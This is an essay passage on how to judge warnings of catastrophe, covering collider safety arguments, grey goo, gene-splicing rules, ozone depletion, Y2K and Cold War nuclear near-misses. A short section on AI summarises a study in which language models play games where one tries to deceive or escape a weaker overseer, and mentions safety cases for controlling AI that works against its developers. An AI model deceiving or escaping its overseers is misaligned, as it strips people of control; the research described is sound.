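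Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. In one, a collision makes a black hole. They assumed that all the collision's energy was packed into the smallest volume they could justify, and calculated that gravity would still be 10²² times too weak to form one. In another, empty space is unstable, like water that has cooled below freezing without turning to ice, and the collision tips it into a different state that spreads at the speed of light.

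The reviewers spent most of their effort on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had converted the whole planet. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to be negatively charged and last long enough to do damage, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The reviewers thought each of these conditions unlikely.

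The reviewers also had evidence that did not depend on understanding strange matter. Cosmic rays, including fast heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon for about 5 billion years. The reviewers estimated that these had caused around 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon would already have been destroyed.

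The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it produces keeps moving fast and may break up before it can settle. Two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Gold is also much rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually fall into newly forming stars and blow them up. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so the paper put the risk from RHIC at less than two in a billion per year.

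That argument has a gap too. If strangelets survive for longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but not for ever, they could decay in space before reaching a star and still last long enough in a laboratory to start converting the matter around them. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined loopholes of this kind and noted that they do not weaken the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues similarly said that an assumption that invalidates the evidence from the Moon does not make a strangelet any more likely.

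Nobody at the time noticed the further problem that people can only observe a planet that has survived. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom showed that the Earth's survival was therefore poor evidence of safety. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

When the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was nearly ready in Geneva in 2008, most of the worry was about black holes. Theorists had once had a reason to think that no such machine could make them, but developments in string theory had undermined it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built a safety case with several layers, which Ord and colleagues describe with some admiration:

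- Several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it did not, black holes made by cosmic rays would normally be electrically charged, and charged ones would stop inside the Earth. The Earth's survival would then show that they are harmless, unless they can lose their charge without evaporating, which known physics makes unlikely.
- If they can, cosmic rays must also have been making neutral black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Any black hole that could eat the Earth quickly would have eaten those stars long ago, and astronomers can see that many are very old.

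### When the safety argument may be wrong

In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It is hard to be that sure of anything, including one's own arithmetic. Ord and colleagues turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

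P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it contains a serious flaw. P(X|A) is the only one of these numbers that a safety report can supply.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The sum is

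P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

It is reasonable to assume that a scientific argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if all journals checked papers as carefully as the top journals do. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one.

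The weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. If it were also one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a billion. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the RHIC argument, and the risk still came out tiny. Ord and colleagues accept that any figure for P(X|not A) is mostly guesswork, but they think anyone who sets it very low should give a reason. For the LHC, they supposed that society would tolerate a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15 percent. They could find no argument for a number that low, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report.

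Critics replied that reasoning like this would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism links pencils to disaster, so *not* dropping the pencil looks just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. That answer applies less easily to a collider that creates new conditions. The practical remedy is to find arguments with different weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This is why the layers in Giddings and Mangano's case are worth more than extra precision in any one of them.

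The LHC has run for years without destroying the Earth. This is almost no evidence that Ord and colleagues were too cautious, because a machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth would almost certainly not have done so either.

The formula matters most when somebody claims that a risk is tiny. It hardly changes an estimate of 10 percent, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But it does affect anyone who argues from past false alarms that the risk from AI is near zero. Suppose the argument, if sound, makes the risk one in a million. Someone who is 90 percent sure that it is sound, and who would otherwise put the risk at 5 percent, should put it at about 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times higher than one in a million.

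### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described another possible global catastrophe. He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If every assembler copied itself once every 1,000 seconds, a single one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler added that they would run out of raw materials long before then. The danger, which people called "grey goo", was a machine that could feed on living things in the open.

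The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the magazine *Wired*. Joy was a distinguished programmer but was not developing nanotechnology, genetic engineering or robotics himself. He feared self-replication in all three fields and wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

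Drexler's calculation shows how quickly replicators could multiply, but it leaves out the energy and materials that the copies would need. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, tried to include them in 2000. Machines that take living matter apart must give off heat, and the faster they work, the hotter they run. He calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the living world, while people would detect the heat from faster ones sooner. His energy balance is somewhat like the one in LA-602, but it estimates how much warning people would get and does not show that the catastrophe is impossible. Freitas also had to assume the properties of machines that nobody had built. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines could never be built, because an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place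 single atoms.

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which withdrew much of the original worry. They argued that a nanotechnology industry would not need free-roaming replicators. It could use small, fixed factories supplied with special chemicals, which could no more escape and live off the land than a car factory could. Someone might still build a dangerous replicator deliberately, though it would be very difficult and they would gain little. Drexler and Phoenix wanted a ban on doing so, but they were more worried about new weapons.

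Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described, so the fear of grey goo has never been tested. It would be a mistake to count it as a disaster that a real technology failed to cause. The forecast that the technology would arrive within a few decades has failed, at least so far.

### Has anyone done the calculation for AI?

Nobody seems to have made a calculation for AI comparable to the one LA-602 made for the atmosphere. Tegmark, who found the gap in the collider argument, co-wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with Engels and others. The paper proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of an AI far more capable than they are. The researchers had language models play games in which one model tries to deceive or escape and a usually weaker one tries to stop it. They used the results to estimate how often a chain of supervisors, each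 overseeing a slightly stronger AI, would succeed.

Even a small risk adds up when people take it repeatedly. If each new generation of AI brought a 1 percent chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having it would fall to one half after about 69 generations.

The estimates varied widely from game to game. Engels and colleagues say that the games are simplified, that the models acted out deception because they were prompted to, and that an estimate for real systems would need more realistic tests. Tegmark has gone further in public, putting the probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Games like these cannot support a number that precise. His request that companies calculate the figure themselves is easier to defend, because if a company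 had to publish its reasoning, critics could check it, as Brunel checked Lardner's calculation about a runaway train.

Some researchers want developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses a proposed safety case for controlling powerful AI that might be working against its developers, and reports that nobody has yet demonstrated such a safety case.

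Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they knew that two nuclei cannot react without meeting, so they could use an upper limit on the reaction rate in their calculation. Nobody has found a similar limit on what a very capable AI could do.

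## Dangers that people acted on: gene splicing, the ozone layer and the year 2000 bug

A false alarm and a self-defeating prophecy look the same afterwards, because the feared harm does not come in either case. To tell them apart, we need a comparison that approximates what would have happened if nobody had acted. Forecasts of wartime bombing in Britain are hard to judge for the same reason, since shelters and evacuation may have reduced the harm.

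When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, how much we can learn about whether the warning was true depends on how effective the precautions were. Suppose someone thinks a warning is as likely to be true as false, and that if it is true, disaster is certain unless people act. If the precautions are sure to work, there will be no disaster in either case, so its absence should leave the estimate at 50 percent. If the precautions would fail half the time, the absence of disaster should lower the estimate to a third. If they are useless, it should fall to zero. Unfortunately, people who disagree about a warning usually disagree about the precautions too.

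### Gene splicing and the Asilomar rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Laboratories grew recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the bacteria might carry a tumour virus into people.

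Laboratory habits gave some reason to worry. Researchers handled viruses on open tables and drew up cultures by sucking on pipettes, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths. SV40 had already reached many people by accident, because some batches of early polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells, contained the virus.

In 1973 the chairs of a scientific meeting wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences that hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", as Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* reports. Paul Berg then gathered a small group of colleagues, who published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'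 Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it.

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The main fears, listed in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), were that a harmless microbe might acquire genes that made it resistant to antibiotics or able to produce a toxin or cause cancer. The participants had few data, and some prominent ones thought there was no risk at all. The participants decided that the work should resume under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976. The rules banned some experiments and, for others, required secure laboratories and weakened microbes that would struggle to survive outside them.

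Officials relaxed the rules as they learned more, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them. If the rules had been preventing a disaster, accidents should have become more common as the rules were relaxed. In 1995, Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health after millions of experiments. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, put the number of experiments at hundreds of millions. Biologists had also discovered that species exchange genes in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed.

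Berg and Singer helped to organise the Asilomar meeting but later concluded that the people who had seen no risk were right. Their verdict is more believable because it contradicts their own earlier judgement. The warning about ordinary gene splicing was therefore very probably a false alarm. The good safety record of ordinary gene splicing is much weaker evidence about the experiments that officials still restrict, or about someone who sets out to make a dangerous germ. Berg says the organisers left biological warfare off the agenda because they had only three days and it seemed a distant problem.

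The moratorium was defensible even if the research turned out to be harmless, because in 1974 nobody could estimate the risk, and a microbe cannot be recalled once it has spread. The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the rules that replaced it loosened as evidence came in. Berg also thinks that scientists earned the public's trust by raising the problem themselves, which helped them avoid restrictive national laws.

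However, Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, draft bills and attempts to stop the research in court. Some biologists thought the public debate threatened them more than the microbes did. Still, a delay like this seems reasonable for finding out how dangerous the research is, provided the rules are loosened when the danger turns out to be small.

### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that burns skin and causes skin cancer. Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Thomas Midgley, the American engineer who helped invent them, had earlier put lead in petrol, despite warnings that it was poisonous.

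CFCs seemed ideal because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine (Cl). The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorine from CFCs was depleting the ozone layer. A chlorine atom is free again after it destroys an ozone molecule, so it can destroy many thousands more before something else captures it. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Chemists had not predicted this hole, which forms because reactions on icy cloud particles release extra chlorine, so the original warning was too mild in this respect.

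Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It began by cutting the production of CFCs, and later amendments ended nearly all of it.

To find out what the treaty prevented, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated these chemicals and production grew by 3 percent a year. The simulated world lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years. They also calculated that by 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin would have more than doubled in summer in the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

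*It's official*, a blog post about the research, notes that the simulation left out the warming of the sea by the extra CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and the chemical effects of stronger ultraviolet light lower in the atmosphere. The simulation also assumed that production would keep growing at 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years, but governments would surely have done something before 2065 as people sunburned more and more easily. It is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened without this particular treaty, but a world in which nobody acts is the right comparison for deciding whether the warning was a false alarm.

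Ozone depletion is the clearest case of a correct warning that averted serious harm, and the simulation is only part of the evidence. Laboratory measurements confirmed the chemistry, and the Antarctic hole appeared before the treaty. Newman told a conference, according to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*, that atmospheric levels of ozone-destroying chemicals fell as scientists had expected after governments restricted production.

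Forecasters would have struggled to predict how well governments would respond. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it did and had been "pretty naive about the politics". A scientist who understood the chemistry perfectly could still forecast too much damage by underestimating the political response.

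### The two-digit year

The year 2000 bug, or Y2K, began as a way to save space. Early programmers stored data on punched cards with 80 columns, so they wrote 1965 as 65. Most assumed someone would replace their programs long before the end of the century.

Storing years as two digits works as long as every date is in the same century. To find the age of a child born in 1995, a program in 1999 subtracts 95 from 99 and gets 4. In 2000 it subtracts 95 from 00 and gets −95, and some programs would drop the minus sign. This happened at the German Opera in Berlin, where the payroll software calculated that employees' young children were in their nineties and stopped the employees' family subsidies. The example comes from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by the engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug.

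The year 2000 bug raised two separate fears. One was that ordinary business software would make calculation errors in payrolls, pensions, bank accounts and stock control. The other was that embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and factory machines, would fail. Engineers often could not repair these chips without replacing the equipment, and nobody knew how many depended on the date. If enough failed at once, electricity and water supplies might fail too, and most predictions of social collapse relied on this possibility.

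Official forecasts were vague at first. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special committee on the year 2000 bug, said he didn't know whether it would be a "bump in the road" or set off a major worldwide recession (FindLaw, *Year 2000 Report*). By December 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which worked under the United Nations, expected only a moderate impact (Government Executive, 1999).

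One reason for the change was better evidence about the chips. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 suggested 0.001 percent, a rate at least 2,000 times lower. Even a chip that failed might do little harm, because in power and telephone equipment "failure" often meant a wrong date in a report. The fear that embedded chips would bring down society was a false alarm, and people could have known this before New Year's Eve. Because the tests measured the chips directly, this conclusion doesn't depend on how well anyone repaired them.

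### What people spent and what failed

Nobody knows what the world spent on Y2K. The Senate committee cites estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion, the second from a magazine journalist. The Commerce Department estimated US spending alone at about $100 billion.

Thomas describes faults that people found by setting a system's clock forward. In 1998 a Swedish utility tried this on a nuclear reactor's computers, which shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did it at an assembly plant, the security system would not let anyone in or out. These tests are the most direct comparison available for a single system, because engineers could see what would have happened if they had left it alone. But the tests don't show how much harm would have followed. A safe shutdown costs a reactor's owner money, but it is much less serious than a nuclear accident.

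The faults could also be rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. Only about three of those, or 4 percent, had a problem with the year 2000. Kraft still had to find them, because it would have had to destroy any food it could not be sure was properly cooked.

Some systems did fail in January 2000. Eight hundred slot machines stopped in Delaware, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its system recorded a film as a century overdue. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process intelligence from some satellites for two and a half hours. Lists of these failures are not very reliable. Thomas includes reports of 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. For American nuclear power plants, the Senate committee lists only minor glitches in non-safety systems at seven plants, though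 it also lists faults at several Japanese nuclear sites. The committee could not verify every incident or confirm that Y2K was the cause.

The worst case in Thomas's lecture happened in Britain, where software that nine hospitals used to assess the risk of Down's syndrome began to miscalculate mothers' ages in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results, and some who should have been identified as high-risk were not offered further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

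### Countries that did very little

The economist John Quiggin argued before 1 January 2000 that most of the work on the year 2000 bug was unnecessary. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, makes the case mainly by comparing countries. The United States, Australia and other English-speaking countries prepared heavily. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. In November 1999 a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, but nothing serious happened in either country. Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, called the experience of countries that did almost nothing "clear evidence that the risks were overstated".

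The spending figures partly support him. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared 50 countries using an index of spending adjusted for each country's number of automated systems. The index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and the Center found no significant difference in outcomes.

Italy is a weaker example than Bulgaria because it did spend a fair amount. Thomas gives figures from the same index, which uses telephone lines as a rough stand-in for computer systems. Italy spent about $97 per line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. The full gap between Italy and the United States was probably wider, because these figures cover only 1999 and American organisations had started years earlier.

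Quiggin also compares organisations within the same country. Many of America's 23 million small businesses were not ready, yet few reported trouble. He infers that most of them successfully followed a policy of "fix on failure", waiting for a program to go wrong and then repairing it. In surveys before 1 January 2000, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. The Senate committee's list includes a report that software malfunctioned at more than 15 percent of small businesses in France. If that is even roughly right, failures were common but had little effect on the French economy.

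Quiggin's third piece of evidence was available before 2000. Many programs deal with future dates, so any faults in handling the year 2000 would start to appear early. Gartner, a consulting firm that had done much to publicise the problem, expected 35 percent of failures to occur in 1999, 10 percent on 1 January 2000 and 55 percent later that year. By late 1999 no critical system had publicly failed, even in poorly prepared organisations, and he argues that this made a disaster in 2000 very unlikely. But many organisations had already made repairs, so the record from 1999 doesn't show how often unrepaired systems would have failed.

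Quiggin argues that so many sensible people overspent because the risks to managers were lopsided. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame, perhaps a lawsuit, if anything broke. It was safer to recommend checking everything, since people could always credit a quiet New Year to the repairs. The threat of lawsuits was greatest in the English-speaking countries, which might explain why they spent so much.

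Other evidence fits this explanation. The management scholar Umpleby (2001) asked why countries that seemed less prepared had no problems. In another account, Umpleby describes the manager of a large British Y2K project who privately expected small effects. He hid this from his superiors because he needed their support to get the repairs done, so an observer could have wrongly counted him among the worried experts.

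### The engineers' replies

Engineers answer that work done in one country also helped others. Countries used many of the same products, so when a supplier corrected its software for American customers, Italian customers could get the correction too. Multinational companies repaired the computer systems in their offices abroad. Countries that started late could also skip equipment that others had already found harmless.

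Repairs also became much cheaper. Repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and people expected a shortage of programmers to push this above $4 by 1998. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. A country that started late could therefore do the same work for a small fraction of the money, so its low spending does not prove that it left its systems unrepaired. The Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much repair work countries did in the last two months of 1999.

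An earlier software fault shows how a warning can protect people who have not prepared. At the end of 1996, a leap year, the control software at an aluminium plant could not handle day 366, and the plant shut down with damage to its equipment. Staff there warned a sister plant in Tasmania, which used the same software but was in a time zone two hours behind, and it switched to manual control in time. Anyone who later compared the two plants would have found that the Tasmanian one, which had not prepared, did better.

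This case is also evidence against Quiggin's claim that earlier leap years had caused only trivial errors, because the fault was expensive to repair after it appeared. The Down's syndrome results are a stronger objection to waiting for failures before fixing faults. That policy works when the failure is obvious, as when a program crashes or prints an absurd bill, but the hospital software kept running and gave believable wrong answers.

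Quiggin has two replies to the argument about shared repairs. First, if safety had required engineers to check vast numbers of individual devices, as the official account said, Italy could not have relied on repairs made in America. Second, if relying on them did work, Australia should have done it too. The first reply is good against the fear of embedded chips but weaker for packaged software, where one correction can serve thousands of customers. The second is a fair criticism of Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, but not every country could have relied on others, because somebody had to write the tools and find the faults.

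The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and says that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin agreed in *Y2K* that critical systems which relied on exact dates needed repair, but he objected to treating everything else the same way, down to checking whether the office microwave was compliant. Both men have a stake in the argument, since Thomas sold Y2K services and Quiggin had mocked the scare in print in 1999.

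Predictions that Y2K would cause technological society to collapse were therefore false alarms, while the more modest warning that banks, payrolls and hospitals would have serious errors unless someone corrected their software was largely a self-defeating prophecy. Quiggin is probably right that a lot of the money was wasted, but the amount is still unknown because neither the Australian nor the American government seriously studied the costs and benefits afterwards.

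### What each comparison can establish

| Comparison | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing before and after officials relaxed the rules | Ordinary experiments are safe without strict containment | Whether the experiments that officials still restrict are safe, or whether caution was unreasonable in 1974 |
| The real ozone layer and a simulated one without regulation | Roughly how much ozone the world would have lost if nobody had acted | What governments would have done later without the Montreal Protocol |
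| One computer before and after engineers set its clock forward | Whether that computer had the fault | How much harm the fault would have caused, or how common it was elsewhere |
| Countries that spent a lot on Y2K and countries that spent little | A country could avoid serious trouble without heavy spending of its own | Whether the world could have done without the repairs, since countries shared software and tools |
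| Large organisations and small firms | Most small firms could repair faults as they appeared | Whether banks and hospitals could safely have waited |
| Y2K failures in 1999 and in 2000 | Whether trouble was growing as the date approached | How often unrepaired systems would have failed |

The same reasoning applies to AI. If developers restrict a dangerous ability or governments impose safety rules, and no disaster follows, the warning could still have been right. The precautions don't show that it was, since people also took precautions against ordinary gene splicing and date-sensitive microwave ovens. Comparisons like the ones in the table would provide better evidence, such as testing an AI system in a secure setting with its safeguards switched off. Like setting a clock forward, such a test could reveal a fault without showing how much harm it would do in the world.

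## Nuclear weapons and what survival can prove

Warnings about nuclear weapons are harder to judge than warnings about payroll software because nobody can rerun the Cold War without its safeguards. People have predicted nuclear war since 1945 and it hasn't happened, but nobody can yet call those predictions false alarms because the weapons still exist. Still, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the more than eighty years since Nagasaki, which should lower the estimated risk by some amount.

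### Predictions with dates

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among the first to make such a prediction. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969), he recalled telling the House of Lords, a few months after Hiroshima, that a general nuclear war was likely and would certainly bring universal disaster. He also correctly told them to expect far more powerful fusion bombs, the first of which the United States tested in 1952.

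In his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind", Russell expected one of three outcomes before the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable happened: human life would end, the survivors of a catastrophe would fall back into barbarism, or a single government would control all the major weapons. None of these had happened when the century ended.

In a later book, *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, Russell compared the policy of East and West to "Chicken!", a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He thought the players might get away with it a few times, but that sooner or later neither would swerve. He gave no deadline, so no number of peaceful years can refute his prediction. Coates, in *Bertrand Russell, nuclear war, common sense*, dates the book to 1959 and adds that Russell's views had changed since Hiroshima and would change again.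 In the late 1940s Russell had wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He was willing to risk war then because he was so sure that a worse one would come later.

C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official, made a famous prediction to an audience of American scientists in December 1960, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*: "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He was describing what would happen if countries failed to agree on a ban on nuclear tests, a condition that is lost when the sentence is quoted alone. Without a ban, he expected the arms race to accelerate and China and several other states to have a stock of bombs within six years. He called this course a certainty of disaster and thought a test ban carried only a limited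 risk.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. China tested its first bomb in 1964, about when Snow expected, but few other countries followed, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. By the end of 1970 there had been no nuclear explosion by accident or in war. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and both times conventional explosives inside some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The superpowers kept testing underground and building more weapons after the partial ban, so it is generous to Snow to say that the ban met his condition.

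Snow argued, as a matter of "statistical truth", that if enough countries make enough bombs, some will go off through accident, folly or madness. That is reasonable as a claim about the very long run, but it doesn't give a date. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, explains in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* why people should ask about the risk per year. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent adds up to about 1 percent over ten years and roughly 10 percent over a century. For Snow's disaster to be even 95 percent likely within ten years, the yearly risk would have to be about 26 percent, and nothing in his lecture supports a number that high.

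### The submarine near Cuba

War might have come close with only a few people knowing. The best-known case happened during the Cuban missile crisis, less than two years after Snow spoke. Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962 with one nuclear torpedo each, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes. According to an earlier collection by the Archive (2012), the captains had spoken orders to use them if an American attack holed the hull.

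On 24 October the Americans set out a procedure for making submarines surface. Their ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges as a signal. The State Department informed the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received the message. A retired American captain who took part in the hunt acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different to the men in the submarines.

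On 27 October American ships cornered one of the submarines, B-59. The man in charge of its radio intercepts later described what happened in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The temperature on board was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting in the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. After an especially loud explosion, he ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to ready it, shouting that the war might already have started. He then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

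Arkhipov told a different story in a 1997 talk in Moscow, his only known public account. The talk appears in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and fired more than 300 shells near the boat. Savitsky was blinded and could not tell what was happening. Arkhipov said that a commander in that position could have dived by instinct, and that nobody on board would then have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it. He used the word "nuclear" only when mentioning a newspaper headline, and he did not describe his own part in the incident.

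Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a third version in 2012. In his account, Savitsky did order a dive and call for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairs. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

These accounts can't all be right. Orlov says Savitsky gave the order underwater, directly to the torpedo officer, while Ketov says he gave it on the surface and it never got through. Ketov was not on board B-59, and Orlov was not on the conning tower. Arkhipov was there, but he was angry at the press for harming the navy's reputation. The commanders mentioned no incident on B-59 in their draft report from December 1962. The Archive infers that they wanted to keep it secret, which is plausible, but they would also have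 left it out if nothing much had happened.

Historians disagree about how close the Cuban Missile Crisis came to nuclear war. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, found that bad communications and failing equipment might have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compared nine published accounts of B-59 and found many contradictions. He concluded that nobody on board deserves to be called the man who saved the world and that the peaceful ending was not due to luck. He had already argued in a book that there was never much danger of nuclear war in 1962. *Nuclear Folly*, a review in The American Scholar of Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, places that view at the opposite end of the debate from Plokhy's.

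The historian Sergey Radchenko is also sceptical. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, in Engelsberg Ideas, he endorses another historian's judgement that the chance of Savitsky starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small". He finds no sign that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, intended to strike the United States, and reports that on 22 October Moscow apparently forbade its forces in Cuba to use any nuclear weapon on the island.

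The sceptics are right that the story of Arkhipov saving the world depends on weak evidence, but they are less convincing when they treat the episode as safe. The accounts from the Soviet side agree that Savitsky was under extreme pressure and could have believed he was under attack, and he had a nuclear torpedo that his opponents did not know about. Even if he had fired it, a general war would have required further decisions in Washington and Moscow, where both leaders badly wanted to avoid one.

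### The false alert of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov told his superiors that the alert was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that he did not trust the new satellite system. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellites' alert.

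The false alert certainly happened, but people disagree about what would have followed if Petrov had reported it as real. He could not launch anything himself. In 2006, when a civic group honoured him in New York, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that nobody would have decided on a nuclear strike based on data from a single system. Ground radars would have had to confirm the attack, and they would have detected nothing. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but its point about the radars is a good one. However, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide, and some of them already feared a surprise attack.

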